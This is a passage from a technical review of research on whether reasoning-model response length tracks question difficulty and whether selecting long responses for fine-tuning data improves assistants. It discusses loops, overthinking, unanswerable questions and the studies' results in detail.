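They then correlated the two adjusted values over all attempts. In the invented example, correct attempts average 1,750 tokens below the mean for their question, and wrong attempts average 1,750 above it. The adjustment reduces the gap between correct and wrong attempts from 5,833 tokens to 3,500. The other 2,333 tokens came from differences between the questions.

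Feng and colleagues compared repeated attempts at the same question. Ten reasoning models each made 16 attempts at each of 300 HARP problems and each of the 198 questions in GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions. For most of the models, shorter attempts at the same question were more likely to be correct. This pattern was most consistent on the three hardest HARP levels. Results were mixed on easier problems, where some DeepSeek models occasionally did better when they wrote more.

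### Why long attempts go wrong

A model that starts with a wrong approach has to write more to recover, and may never do so. This would make failed attempts long even if length itself did no harm. Hassid and colleagues counted words such as "wait" and "alternatively", which often signal a change of approach. In R1-32B's maths attempts, these words appeared an average of 95 times in correct traces and 352 times in wrong ones. Longer traces contain more of these words, but in almost all cases wrong traces still had more when the team compared attempts of similar length.

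Feng and colleagues had Claude 3.7 Sonnet turn each reasoning trace into a diagram of its steps and mark the steps that belonged to abandoned approaches. The share of abandoned steps predicted wrong answers more consistently than length did. Removing the failed branches from incorrect traces raised accuracy substantially, so the models had apparently not fully recovered from their earlier mistakes, even after backtracking.

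The length of a single attempt depends partly on how many wrong approaches the model happens to try. A hard question has more of them, which is one reason the average length over many attempts can still indicate difficulty.

### Very short attempts can fail too

The shortest attempt is not always best. Hassid and colleagues tested four models on three maths contests and GPQA-Diamond, for 16 combinations in total. The longest attempt did worse than a randomly chosen one in all 16, but the shortest did better than a random one in only 12. Their data are stronger evidence against very long attempts than for very short ones.

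He, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *To Think or Not to Think*, found the best length to be somewhere in the middle. They tested three small Qwen3 models on school and competition maths, and put all attempts on a common scale by comparing each with the correct attempts at the same question:

$$z = \frac{L - \text{mean length of correct attempts}}{\text{standard deviation of those lengths}}$$

A *z* of 0 means an attempt is as long as the average correct one, and a *z* of 2 means it is unusually long. On questions the model solved between 25% and 75% of the time, accuracy was highest when *z* was at or slightly below 0, and fell as *z* moved away from that range in either direction. On easier and harder questions, length made little difference to accuracy.

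Some of this follows from the method. If nearly all or almost none of a model's attempts at a question are correct, accuracy cannot vary much with length. The scale is also centred on the correct attempts, so they will tend to lie closer to 0 than the wrong ones, especially when only a few are correct, and this could exaggerate the peak. Still, the result fits the one from Hassid and colleagues, and it makes sense that an attempt can be too short to contain the necessary work.

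The hardest science questions are another exception. Hassid and colleagues found that correct and wrong attempts were about equally long on the third of GPQA-Diamond that was hardest for each model. R1-670B averaged 17,900 tokens for both, and the other three models' correct attempts were slightly longer than their wrong ones. Guessing may explain this. With four options, a model that can't solve a question will still be right about a quarter of the time, and a correct guess should take as many tokens as a wrong one.

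### How much of the difference in difficulty length explains

Zhao and colleagues give the most specific figure, a correlation of 0.349 between the number of reasoning steps and "LLM-perceived difficulty" on MATH, a set of competition problems. Squaring that figure shows that either measure accounts for about 12% of the variation in the other. They don't explain how they measured LLM-perceived difficulty. They also found a statistically significant link between the number of steps and MATH's human difficulty levels, but they give no coefficient for it and describe the human labels as the poorer match.

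*Too long; didn't solve* reports a similar figure for the length of expert-written solutions. Experts wrote its 607 maths problems to defeat Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.2 Thinking, and five other models then tried each problem five times. The share of failed attempts had a correlation of 0.32 with the number of words in the expert's solution and 0.28 with the number in the problem statement. These results don't involve the length of the models' responses, so they support only the first part of the argument, that harder problems need longer solutions. The correlation might be stronger in an ordinary dataset, because this one leaves out most problems that are easy for models. However, a solution's length also depends on its author's style and choice of method.

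A much closer fit in Tu, Li and colleagues' *DyCon* (2026) may seem to contradict these modest figures. Tu and colleagues wanted to shorten reasoning traces by detecting when a model had nearly finished. At each step *s* of a trace, they defined difficulty as the number of tokens still to come:

$$r_s = t_{\text{end}} - t_s$$

Here *t*ₛ is the position of the step and *t*ₑₙ𝒹 is the position where the reasoning ends. The researchers then fitted a linear formula, much like the probes for question difficulty, to predict a rescaled version of this number from the model's activations. The predictions were accurate on new problems, but they were predictions of length, which the researchers had defined beforehand as difficulty. The result shows that a model's activations contain information about how much more it will write, which would be useful to know even if length and difficulty were unrelated.

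They also asked models to rate the remaining difficulty after each step, from 1 (almost solved) to 3 (missing a key insight). The average rating fell as the reasoning went on. The number of remaining tokens also falls by definition, so the two will correlate within a trace whether or not questions with longer traces are harder.

### One attempt, one model, one subject

The length of a single response is a noisy measure of difficulty. In the maths problems that Hassid and colleagues used, a model's longest attempt at a problem was on average about two to three times as long as its shortest, a ratio similar to that between the average lengths for the hardest and easiest thirds. Typical attempts vary less than this, but a developer who collects only one response per question will still often rank two questions in the wrong order. In the invented example, comparing one random attempt at the medium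 question with one at the hard question gives the wrong order a quarter of the time.

Averaging response length over several attempts at a question reduces the noise. *LSPO* (Chen, Koenig and Dilkina, 2025) does this to choose questions for reinforcement learning, where the model makes several attempts at each question anyway. It treats the average length as the model's estimate of how hard the question is.

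Lengths from different models are not comparable. R1-670B solved every problem in its easiest third of maths problems on every attempt, yet it wrote almost as much on them as LN-Super-49B did on its own middle third. On the graded puzzles, Kimi K2 always used the most tokens but never did better than GPT-5, which used the fewest.

Trace length is also an unreliable guide to difficulty when comparing subjects. R1-670B solved 76.2% of the GPQA-Diamond science questions and 78.2% of the competition maths problems, so by solve rate the two sets were about equally hard for it. Its traces averaged 11,843 tokens for science and 18,954 for maths, which is 60% longer. Guessing raises the science score, so the science questions were probably harder than the solve rate suggests, yet their traces were still much shorter.

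Median response length differed by only 23% between NaturalReasoning and OpenMathInstruct-2, and a change of subject and question format can produce a larger difference with no increase in difficulty. It isn't clear which dataset this favours, since a reasoning model may write more about maths and a chat model more about questions that call for an explanation.

The link between length and difficulty holds reasonably well within each of maths, programming, logic and science, so it is not just a result of some subjects being harder and also drawing longer responses. Developers using length should therefore rank questions against others of the same kind, with one model and several attempts at each. But if the questions have known answers, those attempts also give a solve rate, which measures difficulty for that model directly. Developers have most reason to use length for open-ended questions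 on mixed subjects, which have no solve rate, but nearly all of the evidence for it comes from questions with checkable answers.

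## What besides difficulty makes a response long?

A response may be long because the question is hard, unfamiliar or unanswerable, because the task needs a lot of text, or because the model gets stuck repeating itself. Some of these causes lengthen one attempt at a question but not the next, so collecting several attempts reduces their effect. Others lengthen nearly every attempt at a certain kind of question, so more attempts don't help, and a developer who selects by length will keep collecting that kind of question.

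### Mazes with a known number of steps

With ordinary questions, nobody knows exactly how much work a solution takes. Palod, Stechly and colleagues (2025), in *Performative Thinking?*, got around this by using mazes on 30-by-30 grids. A\*, a standard search algorithm, finds the shortest route through a maze by always exploring next the cell *n* with the lowest value of

$$f(n) = g(n) + h(n),$$

where *g* is the number of moves from the start to that cell and *h* is an estimate of the moves left. The number of operations A\* needs gives an exact measure of a maze's difficulty, at least for this algorithm.

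The team generated 500,000 mazes, all with Wilson's algorithm, and logged every step of the A\* search on each. They then trained a model with about 380 million parameters, starting from random weights, to write the log followed by the route. If the model had learned A\* itself, its traces should have been about as long as the A\* logs on any maze.

The model found a correct route in 80% of 1,000 new mazes of the same kind, and its trace length partly followed the length of the A\* log. On grids with randomly scattered walls, trace length did not follow log length. The model found a valid route on only 5 of 100 grids with no obstacles between start and goal, and some of its traces ran to the 32,000-token limit. A log that covered every cell of the grid should take fewer than 10,000 tokens, so these traces must have been full of repeated or invalid steps.

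Palod and colleagues conclude that trace length depends on how far a problem is from the training data, and not on how much computation it needs. Their results support the second claim better than the first. They didn't measure how far each kind of maze was from the training mazes, and trace length on unfamiliar mazes was unrelated to difficulty rather than consistently high. They also gave no correlation coefficients, and looked instead at how close the points on a plot lay to the line where the trace and the A\* log are equally long. Uniform padding would move every point off that line without changing the mazes' ranking by trace length.

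### Does the same thing happen in large models?

A large pretrained model is trained on many kinds of problem, not just one type of maze, so few questions will be as unfamiliar to it as an empty grid was to the small model. Most reasoning models are also trained with rewards for correct answers, while the maze model was trained only to imitate logs. No one seems to have published a repeat of the maze experiment with a large pretrained model.

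The closest parallel is *Correct Chains, Wrong Answers* (2026), which tested models on logic problems with either standard operators, such as AND and OR, or operators the models had not seen before. GPT-4o solved 99.5% of both kinds. Its responses averaged 141 tokens with the standard operators, with a single token for the AND and OR problems, and 343 with the new ones. Unfamiliarity therefore made responses longer without lowering accuracy, although applying a new rule is arguably more work than applying a known one.

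*Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist* (Wang, 2026) describes a dispute over a 2025 report by de Varda and colleagues that reasoning models write more on problems that take people longer. Critics replied that a similar ordering of problems doesn't show a similar process, and that raising a model's reasoning effort had hardly changed its accuracy on five of six tasks. De Varda's team defended the correlation but left its cause open.

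Wang reanalysed part of the same data, including 400 visual puzzles in which the solver must infer a rule from examples. For five reasoning models, the correlation between trace length and the time people took was 0.16 to 0.30. For DeepSeek-V3, a chat model, it was −0.05. The link in the reasoning models was therefore weak on these puzzles, which are quite unlike school maths, but it did not disappear as it had on the unfamiliar mazes. However, the puzzles come from a set that has been public since 2019, so the models may have trained on some of them.

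If unfamiliar questions get longer responses, selecting by length will consistently favour them. This may not be a problem, since a model could learn more from a type of question it has rarely seen.

### Loops and token limits

Reasoning models sometimes repeat the same passage until they run out of tokens. Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, counted a response as looping if the same stretch of about 30 words appeared at least 20 times. On problems from the AIME, a US school maths contest, with randomness in word choice turned off, the small student model OpenThinker3-1.5B looped in 30% of its responses and its teacher, QwQ-32B, in 4%.

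They trace much of this to steps that the student failed to learn. Suppose that at some point the teacher takes the right next step 70% of the time and restates a known fact 30% of the time. A student that can't tell which of five possible steps is right will split the 70% among them, so each gets 14%. Restating the fact, at 30%, is now the student's most probable choice. After restating it, the student is back where it started and makes the same choice again.

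Adding randomness breaks most loops, and providers usually recommend it. But the student models wrote longer responses than their teacher even when they hardly looped. So if a developer uses a small distilled model as the reference model, response length will partly measure how imperfectly that model learned.

A loop is weak evidence that a question is hard. OpenThinker3-1.5B looped on 51% of its attempts at the hardest problems and 13% of its attempts at the easiest. Loops do more harm if a developer keeps the longest responses, because those can be mostly wrong. *Know When to Stop* (2026) reports that on hard problems the small model Nemotron-4B either finished in under 2,000 tokens, with 88% accuracy, or wrote 10,000 to 25,000 tokens and was right 0.6% of the time.

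A single looping response can also distort the average length. If three attempts at an easy question take 2,000 tokens each and a fourth loops until it reaches a limit of 32,000, the mean is 9,500 tokens. The median is still 2,000, so it is the safer choice when a developer has several attempts at each question.

Responses that reach the token limit all have the same length, so a developer can't use length to rank them. In *Medmarks* (2026), a set of medical benchmarks, most reasoning models rarely reached the limit of 32,000 tokens, but MiroThinker 1.5 30B did so 13% of the time. A developer who kept the longest tenth of its responses would have only unfinished ones. Raising the limit doesn't always help. In *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails* (2026), a reasoning model still consistently reached the limit after it was raised from 4,096 tokens to 10,240.

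Some responses hit the limit without strictly being loops. Yue and colleagues found repetition in the chat models' longest responses to contest problems, but they also found lists that could never end, for example where a model was working through infinitely many cases one by one. A filter that checks only for repeated text could miss these.

### Long reasoning on easy questions

Researchers use "overthinking" for reasoning that continues well past the point where it is useful. Zhai, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Thinking is Enough?*, measured it on correct traces by making the model answer early, as Caldarella and colleagues did. If a trace has *N* steps and the model first gives the right answer after step *k*\*, the redundant share is

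$$\rho = 1 - \frac{k^*}{N}.$$

They tested four models on school problems (GSM8K) and competition problems (MATH-500). The redundant share averaged between 61% and 93%. The table shows the average number of steps that three of the models wrote, and the number after which they could already answer correctly.

| Model | School: written | School: needed | Competition: written | Competition: needed |
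|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 12.0 | 2.7 | 21.3 | 7.7 |
| QwQ-32B | 23.0 | 1.2 | 46.1 | 7.2 |
| Qwen3-30B-Thinking | 16.4 | 1.1 | 61.6 | 9.1 |

A needed length of about one step means that the later steps were unnecessary. The first step may not have contained the solution, though, because the models could probably have answered many of the school problems with no written reasoning.

All three models still wrote more on the competition problems than on the school problems, but overthinking made the difference smaller. QwQ-32B needed six times as many steps on the competition problems but wrote only twice as many. When responses to easy and hard questions are closer in length, ordinary variation between attempts is more likely to put the questions in the wrong order.

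Zhai and colleagues blame the way developers train reasoning models. Suppose training maximises

$$P(\text{correct}) - \lambda \, \mathbb{E}[T],$$

where *T* is the number of steps and λ is the penalty for each one. Many training recipes reward only the final answer, so λ is zero and an extra step costs nothing. If an extra step might also help, the best strategy is never to stop. They prove this for an idealised model in which progress is never lost. Real models sometimes abandon a right answer for a wrong one, which gives them some reason to stop, but the argument explains why training doesn't remove unnecessary steps by itself.

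They also argue that a long trace is a sign of struggle in DeepSeek-R1 but a "stable stylistic default" in Qwen3 and QwQ. Only 44% of the longest tenth of R1's competition responses were correct, compared with 93% at the length where it was most accurate. Qwen3 was still correct on 84% of its longest tenth.

The token limit may explain part of this contrast. The stated limit was 8,192 tokens, but it evidently didn't apply to Qwen3's longest responses, which averaged 8,898 words. R1's longest averaged 4,525 words, which may be close to the limit in text full of formulas, so some of R1's failures could be responses cut off by the limit. But Hassid and colleagues found a smaller gap between short and long attempts for QwQ than for R1, so there may still be a real difference between the models.

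### Questions that nobody can answer

Faulty questions are a more serious problem because they always push selection in the wrong direction. Fan and colleagues found that DeepSeek-R1 used about as many tokens on school problems with a missing fact (3,246) as on a set of intact competition problems (3,200), so length made the two sets look equally hard. The counts were also close for OpenAI's o3-mini (1,516 and 1,553), but not for o1 (838 and 2,502).

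In 95.5% of its traces on the broken school problems, R1 questioned whether the problem had a solution. This doubt first appeared at the second step on average, so the extra text was not a search for the fault. Yet R1 pointed out the gap in only 16.5% of its final responses. In between, it reread the question, guessed what the user might have meant and tried out assumptions. When the team asked "What is the value of a?" with no other information, R1 wrote thousands of tokens and answered 2.

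A developer could use early doubts to catch faulty questions, for instance by having a judge read the first few steps of each trace. Reasoning models also express doubt about sound questions, so this would work only if early doubts are much rarer on those.

Training on these responses can make other models write longer responses too. Fan and colleagues fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Qwen chat model on just 50 of R1's responses to formulas with undefined variables. It then wrote much longer responses to school problems in general, wrote even longer ones to broken problems, and pointed out missing information less often. A dataset selected by length could easily contain more than 50 such examples.

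Newer models may be better at spotting unanswerable questions. In *TRIAGE* (2026), models had to plan how many tokens to spend on each question in a set, some of which had no answer. The ten models tested both with and without extended reasoning left out an average of 26% of the unanswerable questions without it and 47% with it, so even with reasoning they set aside tokens for more than half. In contrast to this improvement, the reasoning models that Fan and colleagues tested mostly did worse than chat models.

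Using a chat model as the reference model would avoid much of the problem, since GPT-4o wrote about as much on the broken questions as on the intact ones. But a chat model's response length is a poorer guide to difficulty. *SCoRE* (2025), a test of commonsense reasoning, found that token counts followed difficulty more closely in DeepSeek's reasoning model than in its chat model. Reasoning models write more when an answer doesn't come easily, so their response length helps identify hard questions but is misleading when a question is impossible to answer.

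### Tasks that need a lot of text

Listing fifty capitals obviously takes a lot of text. *SokoBench* (Monti, Nicolini and colleagues, 2026) tested a less obvious case with Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto marked squares. Each puzzle was a corridor one cell wide, with the player at one end, the goal at the other and one box in between, so the whole solution was to keep moving in the same direction. The corridors were 5 to 100 cells long, and the three reasoning models' token use rose almost linearly with corridor length.

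People find these puzzles trivial at any length, but the models' accuracy fell sharply once a solution took more than about 25 moves. Monti and colleagues suggest that the models lose count. If a model has a small chance *p* of slipping at each step, its chance of getting through a corridor of length ℓ is

$$P(\text{success}) \approx (1-p)^{\ell}.$$

With a 2% chance of a slip, that is 60% for 25 steps and 13% for 100.

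A long corridor is therefore a hard question by solve rate, and response length correctly identifies it as one, but it contains no idea that a short corridor lacks. A developer who wants a model to carry out long procedures without errors might want such questions. One who wants questions that call for insight would be collecting the wrong ones, and would not discover the mistake by sampling more attempts at each. This mistake is easy to make with synthetic data, because a generator can lengthen a task just by raising a number in it.

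### When the reference model changes

Different models write long responses to different kinds of prompts, so changing the reference model can change which questions look hardest. For *CASTILLO*, Perez-Ramirez, Kostic and Boman (2025) had 13 open models respond ten times to each prompt in seven datasets. No model consistently wrote the longest or shortest responses. Most wrote more on programming tasks than on general instructions, but Google's Gemma models did the reverse. A developer who selects the prompts with the longest responses from a mixed pool would therefore get more programming tasks with most of these models and more general instructions with Gemma.

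The length of repeated responses to the same prompt also varied, with a standard deviation between 7% and 45% of the average length, depending on the model and dataset. This variation is mostly random, and averaging ten responses cuts it to about a third, but averaging doesn't remove a model's tendency to write more on one kind of task.

Stronger and newer models disagree as well. On the four levels of problems in *Measuring Progress in Reasoning Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification*, the average output in tokens was:

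| Model | Level 0 (easiest) | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 (hardest) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 59,200 | 53,700 | 60,600 | 64,100 |
| GPT 5.4 Pro | 34,900 | 51,200 | 40,900 | 26,900 |

Kimi wrote the most on level 3 and the least on level 1, while GPT 5.4 Pro did the opposite. Each figure is an average over many problems, so variation between attempts alone is unlikely to explain the difference.

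Training can also remove the link between length and difficulty. *m2sv* (2026) tested models on matching street-level photographs to maps, and measured difficulty by how long people took. Gemini 3 Pro wrote more on harder examples. Two small Qwen models fine-tuned for the task wrote about the same amount on all of them, although their accuracy was higher, so a developer can't choose a reference model by accuracy alone. The length of a chat model's responses can be just as uninformative. In *Brevity is the soul of sustainability* (2025), questions whose reference answers averaged fewer than ten tokens drew responses of 20 to 1,500 tokens, depending on the model and dataset.

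How closely two models agree when ranking the same questions by response length would be the most useful figure for a developer, but nobody seems to have published it. Perez-Ramirez and colleagues have released the average response length for every model on every prompt, so anyone could calculate this agreement for their 13 models, though these are mostly older chat models.

*Demystifying Scientific Problem-Solving in LLMs by Probing Knowledge and Reasoning* (2025) identified the science questions that each of four models got right with high reasoning effort but wrong with low effort. The sets for OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini and for Claude Sonnet 4 each overlapped by more than 70% with the set for o3-mini. Different models may therefore need a lot of reasoning for largely the same questions, even when they differ in how much they write. If so, a developer could rank the questions by response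 length for each of several models and average the ranks. This would cancel some of the models' individual habits, but not those they share, such as writing at length about a question with a missing premise.

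## Does training on the longest answers make a better assistant?

Training on the examples with the longest responses usually beats training on a random sample when the dataset contains many very short responses. The advantage shrinks, and sometimes disappears, with better data or a stronger base model.

Here the developer sorts existing instruction-response pairs by response length, regardless of how difficult the instruction is. This did nearly as well as a trained quality scorer on the weaker of the two Deita pools, and other researchers have since tested it more thoroughly.

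### The thousand longest examples

In *Long Is More for Alignment* (2024), Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on the 1,000 Alpaca examples with the longest responses. They compared it mainly with a model trained on LIMA, a set of 1,000 examples that people had picked from community forums or written by hand. GPT-4 judged the two models' responses to 1,030 test instructions. The model trained on long responses won 46.3% of the comparisons, lost 28.3% and tied the rest.

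The model trained on the 1,000 Alpaca examples with the longest answers also beat one trained on the 1,000 that GPT-3.5-Turbo had rated highest, as in AlpaGasus. The two selections hardly overlap, because most of the longest examples had a rating of 3.5, below the AlpaGasus cut-off of 4.5. One likely reason for the lower ratings is that the rating prompt covered accuracy, and a long response has more room for mistakes.

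The advantage is smaller on standard tests. The table shows results for Llama-2-7B. Evol-Instruct is a set of 70,000 synthetic examples, made by having ChatGPT rewrite Alpaca's instructions into more complex ones.

| Training data | AlpacaEval 2 win rate | Average response, characters | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of Alpaca | 2.74% | 586 | 3.74 |
| Alpaca, 1,000 best rated | 2.69% | 745 | 3.63 |
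| LIMA | 2.74% | 1,360 | 3.95 |
| Alpaca, 1,000 longest | 3.16% | 1,810 | 3.96 |
| Evol-Instruct, 1,000 best rated | 4.32% | 1,156 | – |
| Evol-Instruct, 1,000 longest | 4.09% | 1,866 | 4.27 |

Models trained on LIMA and on the longest Alpaca examples score about the same on MT-Bench. On Evol-Instruct, the model trained on the best-rated examples scored slightly higher on AlpacaEval 2 than the one trained on the longest, with much shorter responses, but it lost when GPT-4 compared the two directly. The results also depend on the base model. With Llama-2-13B, the model trained on the longest Alpaca examples lost to the one trained on LIMA in direct comparisons. Mistral 7B scored 5.80 on MT-Bench when trained on the longest Alpaca examples, compared with 6.06 for the best-rated examples and 6.18 for LIMA.

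### Could length bias explain the wins?

A model trained on long responses writes long responses, so a judge with a length bias would favour it. Zhao and colleagues ran several checks and call the combined evidence conclusive, but some of the checks are much better than others.

LIMA's responses are on average more than twice as long as those in the selection of Alpaca's longest examples, yet the models trained on the two datasets wrote responses of similar length on the 1,030 test instructions. Length therefore can't explain much of the Alpaca model's win over the LIMA model on those instructions. On AlpacaEval 2, though, the Alpaca model's responses were a third longer than the LIMA model's.

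The team blocked the token that ends a response until the models trained on all of Alpaca or on the best-rated examples had written 150 tokens. These models then wrote responses about as long as those of the model trained on long examples, but still lost to it. However, a model that has to keep writing after it has finished will probably add filler, so the test put them at a disadvantage.

A fairer check used Mistral models and ordinary prompts. The researchers asked the model trained on all of Alpaca to write a certain number of paragraphs, which brought its average to 197 tokens, but the model trained on long examples still won with an average of 184. It won again when they asked it to use as few words as possible and asked the best-rated model to write more (158 tokens against 143).

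They also raised the limit on response length from 2,048 tokens to 4,096. Their best model's average response on AlpacaEval 2 grew from 1,801 characters to 2,478, but its win rate fell by 0.05 points. This is weak evidence about length bias, because only responses that had hit the old limit could grow, and those were probably already rambling or repetitive. At roughly four characters to a token, the whole increase could come from one response in twelve growing to the new limit.

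Human judgments provide better evidence. In 425 judgments on 100 prompts, people who were told to ignore length preferred the model trained on the longest examples to the one trained on all of Alpaca 71.0% of the time. They may not have been able to ignore length completely, but the difference between the answers is often obvious. Asked for a five-day Swiss itinerary, the model trained on all of Alpaca gave five lines of driving routes, and its last two days repeated its first two. The model trained on long examples planned activities for each day, though it also recommended a cheese that doesn't exist. People did not compare the model with LIMA or with the best-rated examples, so only other models have judged those comparisons.

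Shen (2024), in *Rethinking Data Selection for Supervised Fine-Tuning*, tested the same idea independently and looked at why GPT-4 preferred the longer responses. A human annotator read 50 comparisons in which GPT-4 had preferred the model trained on Alpaca's 1,000 longest examples to the model trained on all of Alpaca. In 33, the annotator judged that both responses followed the instruction about equally well and that GPT-4 had chosen the one with more detail, which the annotator also found helpful. In four, the annotator judged that GPT-4 had chosen a worse response because it was more detailed.

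On benchmarks with fixed answers, the two teams' results differ. Zhao and colleagues averaged four benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning. The base model scored 53.1%, and LIMA raised this to 55.9%. The longest examples and the best-rated ones each raised it by only about one point, so selecting by length had no clear advantage over selecting by rating. In Shen's tests on seven benchmarks, it did:

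| Training data (Alpaca) | Average of seven benchmarks | BIG-Bench Hard |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 47.4 | 39.6 |
| All examples | 46.2 | 36.8 |
| Random selection | 47.9 | 35.2 |
| Best rated | 48.1 | 35.7 |
| Longest responses | 49.9 | 41.3 |

Nearly half of the longest answers' lead over random selection comes from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning tasks. Training on any of the other selections made the base model worse at these tasks. Perhaps imitating short answers trained the model to skip reasoning steps, and the long answers only avoided that damage.

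Length bias doesn't explain all of the improvement, because human readers also prefer the models trained on long examples, and those models score higher on some fixed-answer tests. The bias may still exaggerate the size of the improvement.

### Most of the benefit may come from avoiding short answers

Zhao and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B on the 1,000 shortest, 1,000 longest or 1,000 random examples from three sources, including OpenHermes 2.5, a mostly synthetic collection of about a million examples. The first three columns of figures are MT-Bench scores. The last shows how often the model trained on the longest examples won and lost against the one trained on random examples, with PaLM-2, a Google model, as the judge.

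| Source | Shortest | Random | Longest | Longest against random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | 1.78 | 3.74 | 3.96 | 72.1% won, 9.9% lost |
| Evol-Instruct | 2.34 | 4.03 | 4.27 | 39.7% won, 31.2% lost |
| OpenHermes 2.5 | 1.46 | 4.06 | 4.18 | 84.3% won, 5.3% lost |

Training on random examples instead of the shortest ones adds 1.7 to 2.6 points, while choosing the longest over random ones adds at most a quarter of a point. A developer might therefore get much of the benefit by dropping only the shortest responses, though the team didn't try this.

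The last column looks far more impressive than the MT-Bench scores, especially for OpenHermes. A model that is slightly but consistently better can win most direct comparisons. A model that writes longer answers can too if the judge prefers length, and these figures don't separate the two effects.

In *Rethinking Data Selection at Scale*, Xia, Yu and colleagues (2024) ran a larger test that avoids the problem by using benchmarks whose answers a program can check. They selected 10,000 examples from OpenHermes and from WildChat, a collection of real users' conversations with ChatGPT. To keep a mix of topics, they first grouped similar examples, then picked by length within each group. They compared the result with five random samples.

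| Base model | Pool | Random, average | Random, range | Selected by length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | OpenHermes | 53.0 | 51.6–54.0 | 56.2 |
| Llama-3-8B | WildChat | 53.4 | 52.8–54.4 | 55.5 |
| Qwen2-7B | OpenHermes | 58.1 | 57.0–59.3 | 58.2 |
| Qwen2-7B | WildChat | 59.2 | 58.5–59.6 | 58.6 |

Training on the longest answers raised Llama-3's score by two to three points, more than chance would explain. It didn't help Qwen2, which was the stronger model to begin with. The researchers think weaker base models gain the most from long examples. They also tried six selection methods that were more elaborate than choosing by length, and none was reliably better than choosing at random.

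Comparisons between whole datasets give mixed results too. Harada, Yamauchi and colleagues (2025), in *Massive Supervised Fine-tuning Experiments*, trained more than 1,000 models and found only a modest correlation between a dataset's average length and model performance. *OpenDataArena* (2025), a comparison of more than 120 fine-tuning datasets, reports a correlation of 0.40 between response length and performance overall. The correlation was 0.81 in maths but −0.29 in coding, so a developer who favoured long responses in every subject might make a coding assistant worse. These correlations could also come from other differences between the datasets, such as newer ones having better teacher models.

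### Counting tokens instead of examples

A thousand long examples contain much more text than a thousand random ones, so the student has more to learn from. *"High-Quality" Data for Early-Stage Instruction Tuning* (Necula, Gvadzabia and Serrano, 2026) made a fairer comparison by giving each group of examples about the same number of tokens.

Suppose a dataset contains 300,000 tokens. The researchers sort its examples by some measure, from lowest to highest. The first 100,000 or so tokens' worth of examples form the low bin, the next 100,000 the middle bin, and the rest the high bin. If the measure predicts training value, a student trained on the high bin should do best.

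They tried four measures:

- the total length of the example, prompt and response together
- the response ratio, which is the length of the response divided by the length of the prompt
- the similarity in meaning between prompt and response, as estimated by a small language model
- "semantic density", which is higher when the response uses rarer words

$$\text{response ratio} = \frac{\text{tokens in the response}}{\text{tokens in the prompt}}$$

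Two examples built from Yelp reviews show the difference between total length and response ratio. One asks the model to write a positive review, and the response is a full review. The other gives the model a long review and asks whether it is positive or negative, and the response is the single word "positive". Their total lengths could be the same, but the first has a high response ratio and the second a very low one.

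The team fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B and Llama-3.1-8B on two datasets, Natural Instructions and FLAN. Two models, two datasets, four measures and three bins made 48 training runs. They tested the model twelve times during each run. They measured its perplexity on held-out responses (lower is better), and Claude Sonnet 5 graded its answers to 100 held-out instructions.

Response ratio was the most reliable predictor. Its high bin gave clearly lower perplexity than its other bins, while total length did not separate good data from bad. In FLAN, 85.5% of the examples with the highest response ratios were in the low bin for total length, because long FLAN examples usually have a long prompt and a short answer.

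Similarity looked almost as good as response ratio on Natural Instructions, but on FLAN the middle similarity bin did best. Perhaps similarity only seemed to work because it happened to pick up examples with long answers relative to their prompts. Of the examples with the highest response ratios, 48.7% were in the high similarity bin in Natural Instructions, while 49.2% were in the middle bin in FLAN.

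The researchers ran a cross-ablation. They removed the bin with the highest response ratios, sorted the remaining examples into three new bins by similarity, and trained again. Then they did the reverse, removing the most similar examples and sorting the rest by response ratio. With Qwen on FLAN, the middle similarity bin lost its advantage once the examples with high response ratios were gone, but removing the most similar examples hardly changed the results for response ratio. So some of the benefit of selecting by similarity came from response ratio, which worked without relying on similarity.

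The experiment does not separate response ratio from the amount of answer text, however. The bins have equal numbers of tokens in total, but the student learns mainly from the response tokens, and a bin with high response ratios has more of them by definition. The median lengths show how large the difference is:

| Dataset | High bin: prompt | High bin: answer | Other bins: prompt | Other bins: answer |
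|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Instructions | 134.5 | 9 | 162.5 | 1 |
| FLAN | 44 | 24.5 | 113.5 | 3 |

Going by these medians, answers make up about 36% of the text in FLAN's high bin and 3% in its other bins. For Natural Instructions, the figures are about 6% and 0.6%. The students trained on the high bins therefore had at least ten times as many answer tokens to learn from. That is a good reason to prefer such data when the training budget is a fixed number of tokens, but it doesn't show that each answer token is more useful.

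These answers are also short for a chat assistant. The experiment mostly compares sentence-length answers to one-word labels, so it provides little evidence on whether a 600-word response is better than a 300-word one. Both datasets are largely conventional language tasks, many with answers from people, so the result may not apply to synthetic instructions.

The judge's scores are weaker evidence than the perplexity results. The high response-ratio bin tended to score near the top of Claude's ratings, but the uncertainty ranges of all the bins overlapped heavily. Perplexity may also be biased towards that bin. If it is averaged over answer tokens, as is usual, long answers make up most of the average, and students trained on longer answers have an advantage at predicting them. Necula and colleagues also trained on a 10% sample of each dataset and ran each experiment with only one random seed,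 so another run might give somewhat different results.

### Training settings can change the winner

A student's score also depends on how the developer trains it. Moon, Seo and Lim (2025), in *Call for Rigor in Reporting Quality of Instruction Tuning Data*, repeated the comparison between LIMA and Alpaca's 1,000 longest examples with different settings. They varied four things:

- the learning rate, which controls how much each update changes the model
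- the schedule by which the learning rate falls during training
- the batch size, which is the number of examples per update
- the number of epochs, or passes through the data

Four settings with two values each gave 16 combinations. The researchers trained Llama-2-7B on each dataset with every combination, and GPT-4o compared the results on three sets of prompts. The researchers point to five combinations that would let someone report that Alpaca's longest examples are better, and two that would let them report the opposite.

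The two combinations that favoured LIMA worked poorly for both datasets. Moon and colleagues compared each model on 180 prompts with one trained on the same data using a baseline combination. With one of the combinations that favoured LIMA, the LIMA model lost to its baseline by 121 to 51, and the Alpaca model lost by 136 to 35. Three of the five combinations that favoured Alpaca were also much worse than the baseline. With the best settings they found, the researchers consider Alpaca's longest examples arguably better, in line with the original result.

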